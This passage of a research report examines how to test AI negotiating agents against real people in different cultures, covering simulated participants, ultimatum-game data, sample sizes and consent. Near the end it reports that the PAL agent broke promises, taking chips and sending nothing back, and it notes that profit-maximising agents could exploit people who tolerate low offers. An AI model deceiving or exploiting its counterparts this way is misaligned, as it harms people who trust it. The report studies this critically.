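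International surveys could supply cheaper profiles, but researchers would still have to check them country by country. Guan and colleagues gave their agents profiles from the World Values Survey but compared the average offer only with the general human range of 40 to 50 percent. That comparison can't show whether agents with profiles from one country bargain like people from that country.

### Synthetic cultural agents

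González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja (2025), in *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, used retrieval to imitate six small-scale societies: the Hadza, Machiguenga, Tsimané, Aché, Orma and Yanomami. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.) Researchers had run the ultimatum game with all but the Yanomami.

To build each "synthetic cultural agent", a program searched Google for the society's characteristics, downloaded the top results and picked out the most relevant passages. GPT-4 turned these into a profile that covered the society's economy, kinship, values and similar topics. González Bonorino and colleagues then gave the profile to GPT-3.5 and told it to answer as a representative member of the tribe. They used the strategy method, asking 100 times about each offer from zero to 100 percent of a day's wage, in steps of 10.

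The researchers count the method as a success because the agents' answers differ between societies and "qualitatively resemble" those of real people. From their main statistical test, they conclude that acceptance depends on the society when the size of the offer is held constant. This shows that the profiles change the model's answers, but not that those answers match the ones real people give. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), which examines how researchers validate simulated participants, also describes the comparison with human data as qualitative.

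González Bonorino and colleagues report how many times out of 100 each agent accepted each offer. A separate table of low offers confirms this scale, because its acceptance figures are averages of the same numbers, and its acceptances and rejections add up to 100.

| Simulated society | Accepts 10 percent | Accepts 20 percent | Accepts 30 percent | Accepts half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga | 51 | 42 | 44 | 57 |
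| Orma | 20 | 26 | 38 | 54 |
| Tsimané | 14 | 37 | 44 | 59 |
| Aché | 13 | 29 | 40 | 61 |
| Hadza | 13 | 14 | 43 | 83 |
| Yanomami | 3 | 8 | 17 | 37 |

When offered 10 percent, the simulated Tsimané refused 86 times out of 100 and the simulated Aché 87 times, although real players in both societies refused no offers in the 2001 data. Henrich and colleagues later used the strategy method with real Tsimané, which allows a closer comparison, and fewer than 15 percent refused a 10 percent offer.

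Real Aché received hardly any low offers. But the simulated Aché also refused 39 percent of equal splits, and they accepted no offer more than 69 percent of the time. If real Aché responders had even a 69 percent chance of accepting each offer, the chance that all 51 would accept is less than one in 100 million.

An AI negotiator that practised against the simulated Tsimané would learn to offer 40 percent of the money. The simulated Tsimané accept that offer 59 times out of 100, so the negotiator earns an average of $35.40 when splitting $100, more than it would with any other offer. With real Tsimané, it would earn more by offering 10 percent.

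The agents do somewhat better at ranking the societies. Among the five with field data, the simulated Hadza accepted low offers least often, and real Hadza also refuse low offers more than the other four. But the gaps between the simulated Hadza and three of the other simulated societies are small enough to be chance. Over offers of 10 to 30 percent, the simulated Hadza averaged 23 acceptances, compared with 27 for the Aché, 28 for the Orma and 32 for the Tsimané. González Bonorino and colleagues write that the simulated Hadza refused significantly more than both the Tsimané and the Machiguenga, but their pairwise comparisons support this only for the Machiguenga.

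The simulated proposers' offers also differed greatly from the field results. The simulated Machiguenga agreed to offer 60 percent in 75 of 100 trials, whereas the most common offer among real Machiguenga was 15 percent. This may be because the model treats the profiles, which describe what a society values, as descriptions of what people do. One simulated Hadza refused 60 percent because getting more than the proposer would conflict with an egalitarian culture, but many real Hadza proposers tried to keep most of the money. González Bonorino and colleagues acknowledge that their sources, such as Wikipedia and National Geographic, are mostly by Western writers.

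Without a profile, ChatGPT refused almost every offer of half or less. The profiles made it accept more offers, but still far too few. Kitadai and colleagues' models started out accepting too many offers and needed personas to make them refuse more. A profile that corrects one model could therefore make another worse.

González Bonorino and colleagues acknowledge that their agents refuse more often than people. They suggest that this may be a flaw, or that the profiles may reflect how these societies have become more involved in markets since the fieldwork. Only new fieldwork could test the second explanation. They say the ideal check would be to profile a population that nobody has studied, record the agent's answers, and only then run the experiment with real people. They present the agents as a way to pilot experiments, not as a replacement for participants.

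The 100 answers also all come from a single profile of a "representative" member, so the variation between them reflects randomness in the model rather than differences between people. A current model might do better than GPT-3.5, which is now very old, although González Bonorino and colleagues got similar results with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

### Simulated customers compared with real ones

The most thorough comparisons of simulated and real people come from customer service. In the benchmark τ-bench, an AI agent handles requests such as returning an air purifier or changing a flight, and a language model plays the customer. Two studies in 2026 put real people in the customer's place, which tests whether simulated people are easier to deal with than real ones. Neither study tests bargaining, because the customer has a fixed set of requests and there is no surplus to divide.

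Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 451 people in the United States with 31 simulators on the same 165 tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6 percent of tasks with people and in up to 77.8 percent with simulated customers. It succeeded more often with most of the simulators based on general-purpose models than with people.

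People wrote short messages and gave information when the agent asked, while simulated customers tended to supply everything at the start in polite full sentences. About 29 percent of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1 percent of GPT-4o's. In one task, the agent looked up the wrong flight booking. The person bluntly repeated that it was the wrong reservation, while GPT-4o, as the simulated customer, apologized and moved on to another request. If simulated buyers were equally accommodating about prices, tests using them would miss many of the refusals that a hard bargainer provokes.

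Zhou and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 rate the conversations that participants had rated. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as much more human-like than the participants did, by 1.11 points on a scale from 1 to 3, and gave higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again. Its ratings for whether the agent had completed the task were slightly lower. A tester who used such ratings to find out whether a negotiator annoys its counterparts would probably get too favourable an answer.

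The success rates are rough. Participants judged that the agent had succeeded in about 71 percent of the conversations that τ-bench's automatic check scored as failures. This disagreement doesn't explain the gap between people and simulators, because the same check scored both.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept the agent fixed and changed only the model that played the customer. On 115 retail tasks, the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0 percent with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9 percent with Sonnet 4.5. Two testers could therefore report scores nearly nine points apart for the same agent.

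They then had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria do a selection of 18 tasks, with about 40 participants in most groups. They sorted the tasks by how often the agent had succeeded with simulated customers, then calculated the average gap between that rate and its success with people. These are the results for participants aged 18 to 34:

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Average gap from the simulation |
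|---|---|---|
| United States, Standard American English | 49.2 percent | 13.0 points |
| Kenya | 43.5 percent | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7 percent | 17.6 points |
| India | 46.2 percent | 18.9 points |
| United States, African American Vernacular English | 41.0 percent | 18.9 points |

Simulated customers matched Indian participants and speakers of African American Vernacular English least closely. Across all age groups in the United States, the agent succeeded at 50.6 percent of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 percent for speakers of African American Vernacular English, a statistically significant difference. The differences in success between countries could be due to chance.

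Part of the gap in every row probably comes from how Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks. They used only five simulated runs per task, so an agent that failed all five may have done so partly through bad luck, and it would be expected to do better on that task with anyone. Every group drew on the same 18 tasks, so this can't easily explain why the simulation fitted some groups worse than others.

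The agent also failed for different reasons with people than with simulated customers. The researchers examined 45 failures from each group and blamed the customer alone for 62 percent of the failures with people and 40 percent of those with simulated customers. Real customers misunderstood instructions or followed them only partly. Testing a negotiator only on simulated people would expose it to less of this confusion.

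The two studies' results differ somewhat on whether better prompts would help. Seshadri and colleagues narrowed the gap for some of the worst-fitting groups by telling simulated customers to be less polite. Zhou and colleagues wrote a longer persona prompt for GPT-5-mini, based on what they had learned about real customers, and tried it on 50 tasks. The share of polite messages fell from 44 to 28 percent, closer to the human 11 percent. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7 to 13 percent, compared with 6 percent for people, and the model showed less emotion despite being told to show frustration. Its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index.

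### The same persona in another language

A firm that sells in several countries would need its simulated customers to speak several languages. Eom and Khandwekar (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation*, tested whether the language changes how simulated customers bargain. They had two copies of Gemini 3.6 Flash haggle in English and in Korean over 12 items from the American site Craigslist, such as cars and phones. The prompt told some buyers to be cooperative and others to be headstrong, and gave a third group no persona. In half of the 432 negotiations, the seller needed cash quickly.

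| Buyer's persona | Agreement in English | Agreement in Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 98.6 percent | 98.6 percent |
| None | 25.0 percent | 73.6 percent |
| Headstrong | 34.0 percent | 59.7 percent |
| All | 52.5 percent | 77.3 percent |

In English, buyers given a headstrong persona reached agreement slightly more often than buyers with no persona, but in Korean they did so less often.

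Buyers opened with almost the same offers in both languages, but sellers later conceded more in Korean, by about 35 percent of the distance between the two sides' target prices. Agreed prices were also lower in Korean, though they are hard to compare because the cases that ended in a deal differed between the two languages.

The size of the gap is probably specific to this model and prompt. English-speaking buyers with no persona often treated their target price as an absolute limit and walked away, which made agreement in English unusually rare. When Eom and Khandwekar repeated the experiment with Qwen3.7 Flash, agreement was again more common in Korean (48.6 percent) than in English (34.7 percent), but the confidence interval for the difference reached zero.

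These results don't show how Koreans haggle, because the items, places and dollar prices were all American and no Korean buyers or sellers took part. The researchers also translated the persona instructions, so the Korean wording for a headstrong buyer may be stronger or weaker than the English. Whatever the cause, a persona that matches people in English needs a separate check in every other language.

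### Fitting simulators to human behaviour

Defenders of simulated people can reply that these failures mostly come from models not trained on the right data. Zhou and colleagues included four models trained to imitate users or sound human, and these came no closer to people than the general-purpose models, but none had been trained on data from customers doing these tasks.

The clearest success comes from simulated users of a conversational search system. In *AutoSim*, Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer (2026) trained a classifier to tell real users' messages from simulated ones and scored it on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. No prompt they tried brought the score below 0.85. When they retrained a small model on real users' messages, the score fell to 0.45, so the classifier could no longer tell the model's messages from real ones.

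Retraining the simulator also made the evaluation more accurate. When real users' queries found little, the prompted simulator overestimated the search system's quality by 0.136 on a scale from 0 to 1. The retrained simulator overestimated it by 0.014, which is small enough to be due to chance. Telling the prompted simulator to write short messages fixed only part of the error. The result shows that retraining can work, but search users never have to accept or refuse a deal, so it doesn't show that retraining would work for bargaining.

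In *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026) simulated people playing Qian and colleagues' chip-trading game, which involves bargaining, and two other kinds of game. They used a language model to score 144 people from 0 to 10 on up to 20 traits, based on records of their trades with two or three colours of chips. Another model then played the game with these profiles in its prompt. The researchers looked for the traits that made the simulated results most like the human ones, then tested those traits on four-colour games that 72 other people had played.

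They scored each simulation by its distance from the human results:

score = 100 × (distance of random play − distance of simulation) / (distance of random play − distance of a second human sample)

A simulation scores 0 if it matches people's behavior no better than random play does, and 100 if it matches as closely as another group of people would. Without profiles of the people, the model scored 40.5. With all 20 traits in each profile it scored 53.1, but with only one, the tendency to propose trades involving many chips, it scored 77.5.

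This is the best evidence for the defenders, because both the people and the version of the game were new. But Na and colleagues compared only the share of the possible surplus that each group achieved, and people and GPT-4o had tied on that measure while trading on very different terms. A score of 77.5 therefore doesn't show that the simulated traders would refuse the offers that people refuse. The simulation became less accurate when the profile described how much a person needed to gain before accepting a trade, which is the reported trait closest to a minimum acceptable offer.

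Profiles from one kind of game also transferred unevenly to another, and sometimes gave worse results than using no profile. A tester who fits simulated people to ultimatum games can't assume they will haggle realistically over a used car.

Simulated people tend to give the same answer, but a different type of model may help. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested decision models, which assign a probability to each option on a list instead of writing text. The tests used five economic games, including both roles in the ultimatum game. The four strongest decision models came closer to the spread of human answers than ordinary language models in 79 of 80 comparisons, although the language models were better at giving the most typical human answers.

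In an experiment about job choices, the language models switched abruptly from one job to the other once the pay gap reached a certain size, while the decision models shifted gradually, as real applicants did. A responder that shifted gradually would give a tester a sloping acceptance curve instead of a single threshold to exploit. But the results for the games are averages over seven roles, so they don't show how well any model matches ultimatum responders. Saxena and colleagues also didn't try to imitate particular populations in those games. They call for tests on culturally diverse populations and cite a study in which Jev, one of the four models, defaulted to American values.

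### What validation would justify using them

A tester should fit simulated people to one group and check them against different people from the same population, as Na and colleagues did. In a bargaining test, the check should compare how often simulated and real people accept each offer, including very low and hyperfair ones. Matching the average offer or deal rate isn't enough. If the real negotiations will last several rounds, the check should also cover what people do after refusing an offer.

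How closely simulated people must match real ones depends on the decision. An offer of 20 dollars out of 100 earns the proposer more on average than an equal split only if fewer than 37.5 percent of people refuse it. If 55 percent of real people refuse and 45 percent of simulated people do, the simulation still ranks the two offers correctly despite the ten-point error. But if 40 percent of real people refuse, an error of three points can reverse the ranking.

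Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing many agents with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks and reporting whether the ranking holds. For negotiators, the tests with people should include agents that score well by being aggressive, since simulated people are most likely to overrate them. Agreement between several simulators can't replace testing with people, because the simulators may all be too accommodating.

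Testers can also correct the simulation with answers from a modest number of real people. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026), a paper on methods for negotiation research, describes a design that does this. Suppose 80 percent of 1,000 simulated people accept an offer. The tester then puts the same offer to 100 real people and to simulated versions of those 100. If 60 of the real people and 78 of their simulated versions accept, the simulation is 18 points too high. Subtracting 18 points from the original 80 percent gives a corrected estimate of 62 percent.

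This correction works even when the simulation is badly biased, but it saves money only if the simulation can predict individuals. Suppose that 60 percent of people accept and the simulation predicts 80 in 100 people correctly, with its mistakes split evenly between false acceptances and false refusals. In the simplest version of the method, 100 real people are then about as informative as 120 would be without the simulation. If the simulation gives everyone the same answer, it adds nothing. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) reports that simulated groups can match human cooperation overall without matching individual behaviour, so a simulation that fits the group well may not save money.

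Validating simulated people for a single take-it-or-leave-it offer requires data on how often real people accept each possible offer, and a tester who has those data doesn't need the simulation. Simulated people are more useful in long negotiations, where there are too many possible conversations to try with real people. No published simulator has yet passed a check against human bargaining data in any population.

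## Which human populations a valid test needs

A firm that says "our agent bargains acceptably with people in Kenya" needs evidence from people in Kenya, gathered under conditions like those in which the agent will work. If the agent will haggle in Swahili, tell people it is an AI and pass its earnings to a company, then a test in English with an unidentified proposer may not show how people will respond to it, even if every participant is Kenyan. Whether a result holds for people and conditions outside the study is a question of external validity.

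"Acceptably" also needs a definition. It could mean that people seldom refuse the agent's offers, or that they think the offers are fair. In Isanga, Tanzania, responders accepted very low offers themselves, but onlookers paid to punish people who made similar offers to others, so a test should measure both refusals and judgments of fairness.

### Carrying results from one population to another

Nobody can test an agent on every population, so researchers need to know when a result from one carries over to another. *External Validity* (2015), by the computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim, gives a formal method for deciding this. Researchers state how the target population may differ from the one they studied, and the method determines whether they can calculate the result for the target and, if so, with what formula.

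In a simple case, the two populations differ only in their mix of some characteristic, such as age, and people of the same age respond alike in both. The calculation is then a reweighted average:

acceptance in the target = sum over age groups of (acceptance in that group in the test × that group's share of the target)

Suppose 80 percent of younger people and 50 percent of older people accept an offer. A test sample that is 80 percent young would show 74 percent acceptance. For a target population that is 30 percent young, weighting the same two rates by age group gives a predicted acceptance of 59 percent.

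Reweighting a sample from one population to represent another works only if people of the same age and income respond alike in both. Henrich and colleagues found that age, schooling, income and similar characteristics leave much of the difference between populations in minimum acceptable offers unexplained. Reweighting an American sample to match Kenyan ages and incomes would therefore leave much of the difference between the two countries in place.

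Even an effect that has been replicated many times may be missing in a new population. People usually give more to those they are close to, and *Generalizability is not optional* found this pattern again among Americans. But when the researchers adapted the experiment for places in Bangladesh and Indonesia where few people read well, social distance had no independent effect on generosity. Their checks suggested that problems with the method alone could not explain this. *A Causal Framework for Cross-Cultural Generalizability* recommends using an explicit causal model to determine which conclusions a comparison between populations can support.

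### A design based on the 2006 study

The 2006 study of costly punishment is a good model because it used one procedure in very different places. A tester would need to change a few parts of that procedure for an AI proposer.

The tester should list the groups the agent will deal with, then choose those whose norms are most likely to differ. Community size and dependence on markets can help the tester guess which groups these are. Countries are too coarse a unit, since the Gusii and the Samburu, at opposite ends of the range, both live in Kenya. A company whose agent will buy crops and livestock across Kenya might sample Gusii farmers, Samburu herders and traders in Nairobi. Within each group, the tester should invite randomly selected adults, as Henrich and colleagues usually did.

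The sum to divide should depend on local wages. Henrich and colleagues used one day's wage and paid everyone a further 20 percent of that for showing up. In rural Missouri, the sum was $50, based on the minimum wage. In some of the other places, $50 would have been worth many days' work, and people refuse offers less often when more money is at stake. The tester could then mistake an effect of poverty for a norm of accepting low offers. If the agent will bargain over much larger amounts, some participants should too.

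Fluent speakers should present the instructions in the local language. Researchers should first check the script by back-translation, in which one person translates it, another translates it back, and the researchers compare the result with the original. For an AI negotiator, this check should also cover the agent's messages and the words that describe it, because "program", "robot" and "assistant" may suggest different things.

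Henrich and colleagues taught each player individually, with real cash laid out on a taped diagram, and checked that everyone understood the payoffs. Someone testing an AI should also ask participants who or what chose the offer, and who receives the rest of the money if they accept. Without the answers, the tester can't tell whether a participant who ignored the AI's involvement didn't care about it or hadn't understood it.

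A test should also keep players' decisions private. In the 2006 study, research assistants turned away while players decided, and kept those who were waiting from talking to those who had finished. Players knew they were matched with somebody from their own village or local group, but not with whom. People may treat a neighbour differently from a distant company, so a tester should change this part of the script to describe the kind of owner the agent will really have.

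The tester should randomly assign participants to at least three versions of the game. In the first, a person makes the offer and keeps the rest. In the second, an AI makes the offer and a person keeps the rest. In the third, an AI makes the offer and nobody gets the rest. Comparing the first two shows the effect of using a machine, and comparing the last two shows the effect of having a human beneficiary. A human beneficiary made people much more accepting in Osaka but not in the larger ChatGPT experiment.

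Each population needs all three versions, because the effect of disclosing the AI may vary between populations. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) used two games that set self-interest against mutual benefit. Americans cooperated significantly less with artificial agents than with people, but the researchers did not find the same readiness to exploit artificial agents among participants in Japan.

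The effect may also depend on the size of the offer. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) examined which refusals people consider appropriate when a language model, rather than a person, makes the offer. The study aimed to compare low offers with hyperfair ones, and a test of a negotiator should include both.

Finally, the tester should use the strategy method for offers from 0 to 100 percent, in steps of 10 percentage points or smaller. Asking only for the lowest acceptable offer doesn't show whether people would refuse high ones. Henrich and colleagues asked only for the lowest in Missouri because they hadn't initially considered that people might refuse more than half, so their only American data on these "hyperfair" offers come from university students.

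### Do recorded answers match live ones?

The strategy method greatly increases the amount of data. *The strategy versus the direct-response method* (Brandts and Charness, 2011) describes a game played by 66 pairs in which only five first movers made the choice that gave the second player a decision. The strategy method produced 66 responses, where live play would have produced five.

People may not respond to a real offer the way they said they would. Brandts and Charness reviewed 29 comparisons between live responses and the strategy method, in which people say in advance how they would respond to each move the other player could make. Sixteen found no difference, four found a difference and nine had mixed results. Punishment tended to be lower under the strategy method. In one ultimatum experiment, 39 percent of responders said in advance that they would accept 2 out of 10, but nobody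 who received that offer live accepted it.

Chen and Schonger (2023), in *Invariance of equilibrium to the strategy method II*, found the opposite. In a laboratory in Magdeburg, Germany, they randomly assigned responders to answer either a live offer or every possible offer in advance. For offers of the same size, acceptance was 18 percentage points higher when the offer was live. Replacing the words "proposer" and "respondent" with "dictator" and "subject" widened the gap to 27 points. The players divided only one euro, so the gap might differ for a day's wage.

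An error of this size could change which agent wins. An agent that offers 10 dollars out of 100 earns less than one that offers an equal split if more than 44 percent of responders refuse the 10 dollars. Suppose 55 percent say they would refuse, but the live refusal rate is 18 points lower, at 37 percent. The stated refusals would then favor the agent that offers an equal split, although the agent that offers 10 dollars would earn more in live play.

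Since the error could go either way, a tester should follow Chen and Schonger's advice and compare the two methods in a pilot. This is easier with an AI proposer because people seldom make very low offers, while a program can make as many as the tester needs. The tester can also truthfully tell participants where the offers came from.

### Scoring new agents with old answers

Recorded acceptance curves let a tester score new agents on one-shot offers without recruiting anyone else. The tester asks the agent for many offers under the conditions in which the responders answered, then calculates

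average earnings = sum over offers of (how often the agent makes the offer × what it would keep × share of the population that accepts)

Take two invented populations. In the strict one, 45 percent of people accept 20 dollars out of 100, 60 percent accept 30, 80 percent accept 40 and 95 percent accept 60. In the tolerant one, the figures are 92, 95, 97 and 70 percent, because some people there distrust very generous offers. Three agents would score as follows:

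| Agent's offers | Average earnings, strict population | Average earnings, tolerant population | Average of the two | Refusals, strict | Refusals, tolerant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 36 | 73.60 | 54.80 | 55 percent | 8 percent |
| Always 40 | 48 | 58.20 | 53.10 | 20 percent | 3 percent |
| Half 30, half 60 | 40 | 47.25 | 43.63 | 22.5 percent | 17.5 percent |

Adding a fourth agent would require only one more row. *Recombinant Estimation for Normal-Form Games with Applications to Auctions and Bargaining*, by the economists Mullin and Reiley, uses the same principle to get more from a completed experiment. If 50 proposers and 50 responders have recorded their complete strategies, researchers can calculate the results of all 2,500 possible pairings instead of only the 50 that occurred. In an auction and an ultimatum game, recombining the strategies was as good as increasing the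 sample by 40 to 200 percent. The gain is smaller than fifty-fold because each person appears in 50 of the pairings.

For the same reason, scoring a thousand agents does not make the curve more accurate. Developers could also tune their agents to accidental features of the curve, so the tester should keep some responders' answers secret for the final score. The curves will need updating as norms change and people get used to bargaining with AI.

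Recorded curves don't work for free-form negotiation. If each side can make three offers in steps of 10 percent, there are 11⁶, or about 1.8 million, possible sequences of offers, not counting explanations or threats. A person who would accept 30 percent from a polite agent may refuse it from one that has repeated the same demand five times. Testing this requires people to negotiate with the agent live.

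In *A Cultural Sensitive Agent for Human-Computer Negotiation*, Haim, Gal and colleagues (2012) tested their agent, PAL, in live play against 157 students in Lebanon, the United States and Israel. The players negotiated over coloured chips that they needed to cross a board, and either side could break its promises. Collecting the data from one game took a session of 70 to 80 minutes.

Testers would often need larger live samples. A tester needs about 200 people per agent in each population to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between an agent that closes 90 percent of deals and one that closes 80 percent. It therefore makes sense to use recorded curves to eliminate agents that make bad offers, and save live participants for the few that remain.

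### How many people, and from how many places

The sample a tester needs depends on whether the result is about one population or many. For a result about many populations, the most important quantity is the intraclass correlation (ρ), the share of all variation that lies between populations. It would be 0 if populations did not differ on average and 1 if everyone within each population were identical. Henrich and colleagues' figure of 34.4 percent for minimum acceptable offers gives ρ ≈ 0.344.

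Suppose the tester samples m people from each of k populations and wants the average minimum across all populations. As a fraction of the total variance between people, the variance of that estimate is

ρ/k + (1 − ρ)/(k × m)

The left-hand term is the error from having only k populations, and the right-hand term is the error from having only m people in each. The estimate from n independent people, each from a separate randomly chosen population, would have a variance of 1/n. Dividing 1 by the formula's result therefore gives the number of independent people the sample is worth:

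| Sample | People | Equivalent number of independent people |
|---|---|---|
| 450 from one population | 450 | 2.9 |
| 150 from each of 3 populations | 450 | 8.6 |
| 30 from each of 15 populations | 450 | 41 |
| 10 from each of 45 populations | 450 | 110 |
| 96 from each of 15 populations | 1,440 | 43 |

A sample of 450 people from one place estimates an average across populations about as precisely as three independent people would. Recruiting more people there would hardly help, because the equivalent number of independent people cannot exceed 1/0.344, or about 2.9. Spreading the same 450 people over 15 populations raises that number to about 41.

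These figures apply if the tester chose the populations at random from all those of interest, chose people at random within them, and gave each population equal weight. They also require people to vary equally within every population, but minimums varied far more in rural Missouri than among the Gusii. The correlation of 0.344 is also uncertain. Correcting for chance differences between small samples lowers it to about 0.32, and including Ghana and Siberia lowers the uncorrected figure to 0.292. At 0.292, the 450 people from one population would be equivalent to 3.4 independent people, so the conclusion barely changes.

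The correlation could be much lower among the places where a particular agent will work, because Henrich and colleagues deliberately chose populations with very different ways of life. If an agent will only bargain in large cities whose people have similar norms, the correlation might be 0.05, and 450 people from one city would provide about as much information as 19 people sampled independently across those cities. Nobody has measured this correlation for the customers of AI negotiators.

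For a result about one population, the number of other populations doesn't matter. To estimate the share who refuse a particular offer to within d, with 95 percent confidence, the tester needs

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the true share. The hardest case is p = 0.5, and for d = 0.1 it gives 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 96 people. This assumes a random sample of independent responders. If many come from the same few households, the tester needs more.

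With 30 responders, about the number per population in the 2006 study, the margin of error is 18 points in either direction. If half of them refuse an offer of 10 dollars, the population's true refusal rate could easily be above or below the 44 percent break-even point. Estimating the refusal rate to within 10 points at every offer at once takes more people than at a single offer, up to about 185.

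A tester with a limited budget therefore has to choose between recruiting 30 people in each of 15 populations, which can show how much norms differ, and recruiting about 100 in each of four or five, which can show whether an agent suits those places.

### Reporting results by population

An agent's average score across countries can hide large differences between them. In *An Adaptive Agent for Negotiating with People in Different Cultures* (2011), Gal, Kraus and colleagues tested an earlier agent in the same chip game with about 200 students in Lebanon and the United States. Averaged over both countries, the agent did as well as people. But it beat the Americans and lost to the Lebanese, who exploited its readiness to keep its promises. A developer who saw only the average would not have known that the agent needed fixing for Lebanon.

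A report should therefore give the agent's earnings, the other side's earnings and the refusal rate separately for each population, as well as the worst result. In the invented example above, the agent that always offers 20 dollars has the highest average, but more than half of the strict population refuses its offer. The agent that always offers 40 dollars does best when each agent is judged by its result in its worst population.

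When samples are small, the worst result among several populations is partly due to chance. If 20 percent of people in each of 15 populations would refuse an agent, and the tester samples 30 from each, the highest measured refusal rate will typically be about 33 percent. The tester should report a margin of error and retest the population with the worst result, using new people, before drawing conclusions about it.

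Testers should also report how often an agent's offers are too low or too high for people to accept. They could define the acceptable range as the offers that at least 80 percent of a population would take. In the invented tolerant population, an offer of 60 dollars is too high to fall within that range. Henrich and colleagues calculated a similar limit, the offer that gives a proposer an 80 percent chance of acceptance. Across populations, this limit had a correlation of 0.42 with the average offer, compared with 0.14 for the average minimum that responders would accept. This suggests that proposers pay more attention to the stricter responders than to the average one.

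### Local norms or one standard

A developer with reliable results for every population still has to decide whether the agent should treat people in different places differently. An agent that only maximizes its own earnings would offer 10 percent in eight of the populations in the 2006 study and half in two others. A person in one of those eight populations would get a fifth as much from the same deal as a person in the other two, because people there rarely punish a low offer. More educated populations tended to have higher minimum acceptable offers, so the agent would tend to offer the least to people with the least schooling.

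PAL shows how an agent can learn to take advantage of people's good behaviour. In the games used for training, Lebanese players kept their promises more often than Americans or Israelis. In a game that Haim and colleagues describe as typical of Lebanon, PAL agreed to a trade that would let it finish, received the chips and sent nothing back. It outscored people in all three countries. PAL broke its promises more often in the United States than in Lebanon, so it did not simply treat the most reliable people worst. But breaking a promise could lower its score only through its effect on the rest of the game.

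Two of its designers, the computer scientist Kraus and the psychologist Michele Gelfand, had disagreed about this kind of behaviour. On a web page about the collaboration, Kraus recalls that Gelfand wanted a cooperative agent because people break agreements they consider unfair. Kraus thought that the agent should maximize its expected utility, and that the calculation should include broken agreements if unfairness caused them. Kraus's approach works when unfairness eventually lowers the agent's utility. It doesn't protect people who keep an unfair agreement and never complain, and an agent would offer these people the least.

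A single standard for everyone, such as an equal split, would avoid this, but the agent's owner would earn much less in populations that accept smaller shares and may see nothing wrong with them. The developer would also be applying one society's idea of fairness to all the others.

Adapting to local norms is easier to defend if the agent adapts to what people consider fair instead of what they will put up with. In Isanga, an agent guided by refusals would offer 10 percent, while one guided by the onlookers would offer about 30. This approach would not help the Tsimané of Bolivia, whose responders and onlookers both tolerated very low offers. To protect them, the developer would need a minimum offer everywhere and let the agent adapt only above it. Acceptance curves can show what this minimum would cost the owner, but not how high it should be.

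### Cost, consent and the people whom panels miss

Payments to participants need not be the main expense. If the sum to be divided is one day's wage and the show-up fee is a fifth of that, a test with an AI proposer costs at most 1.2 days' wages per responder. Testing 96 responders in each of 15 populations would then cost at most 1,728 days' wages, or three times as much if each of the three versions of the game needs its own sample. Travel, translation and researchers who know the area would cost extra. Developers could share the cost, since one set of curves can score all of their agents.

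Large international experiments are possible. *Global Evidence on Cooperation* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2025) reports on a single cooperation experiment, with real rewards, involving more than 50,000 people in 125 nationally representative samples. *Homo cooperans* (2026) found that about two thirds of 101,123 people in 125 countries chose to cooperate, and that the strength of the influences on that choice varied between countries. Neither study measured refusals of unfair offers, but a similar project could. Even so, a national sample of 400 would include only about four people from a group that makes up 1 percent of the country, so testers would need to sample such groups separately.

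Researchers in the 2006 study told participants that they could leave at any time and that only the lead researcher would know their decisions. Testers of AI negotiators should also tell people whether they might face a machine. Haim and colleagues told PAL's opponents that they would be playing with people, and their institutions' ethics boards approved the study. Experimental economists generally forbid such deception, as Brandts and Charness point out. A tester who wants to study undisclosed AI can instead tell people, before they decide, that the offer may come from either a person or an AI.

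Online panels, whose members take part in studies for pay, are much cheaper than fieldwork but leave many people out. Seshadri and colleagues recruited most of their participants for the customer-service study through the platform Prolific. Prolific had too few people available in Nigeria, so they asked participants there to help find others. This method, called snowball sampling, tends to recruit people who know and resemble one another. Outside the United States, they could recruit only people aged 18 to 34, and all participants had to be proficient in English. They also paid the same amount in every country, which they considered fair, but in a bargaining test this would make the stakes higher where wages are lower.

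A panel may miss the people whose norms differ most from those of its members. The Samburu and Hadza participants in the 2006 study averaged less than two years of schooling, so few could have taken part in a written study in English. This may not matter for an online shop whose customers resemble the panel, but a livestock buyer whose agent will bargain with Samburu herders by phone would have to send researchers to them.
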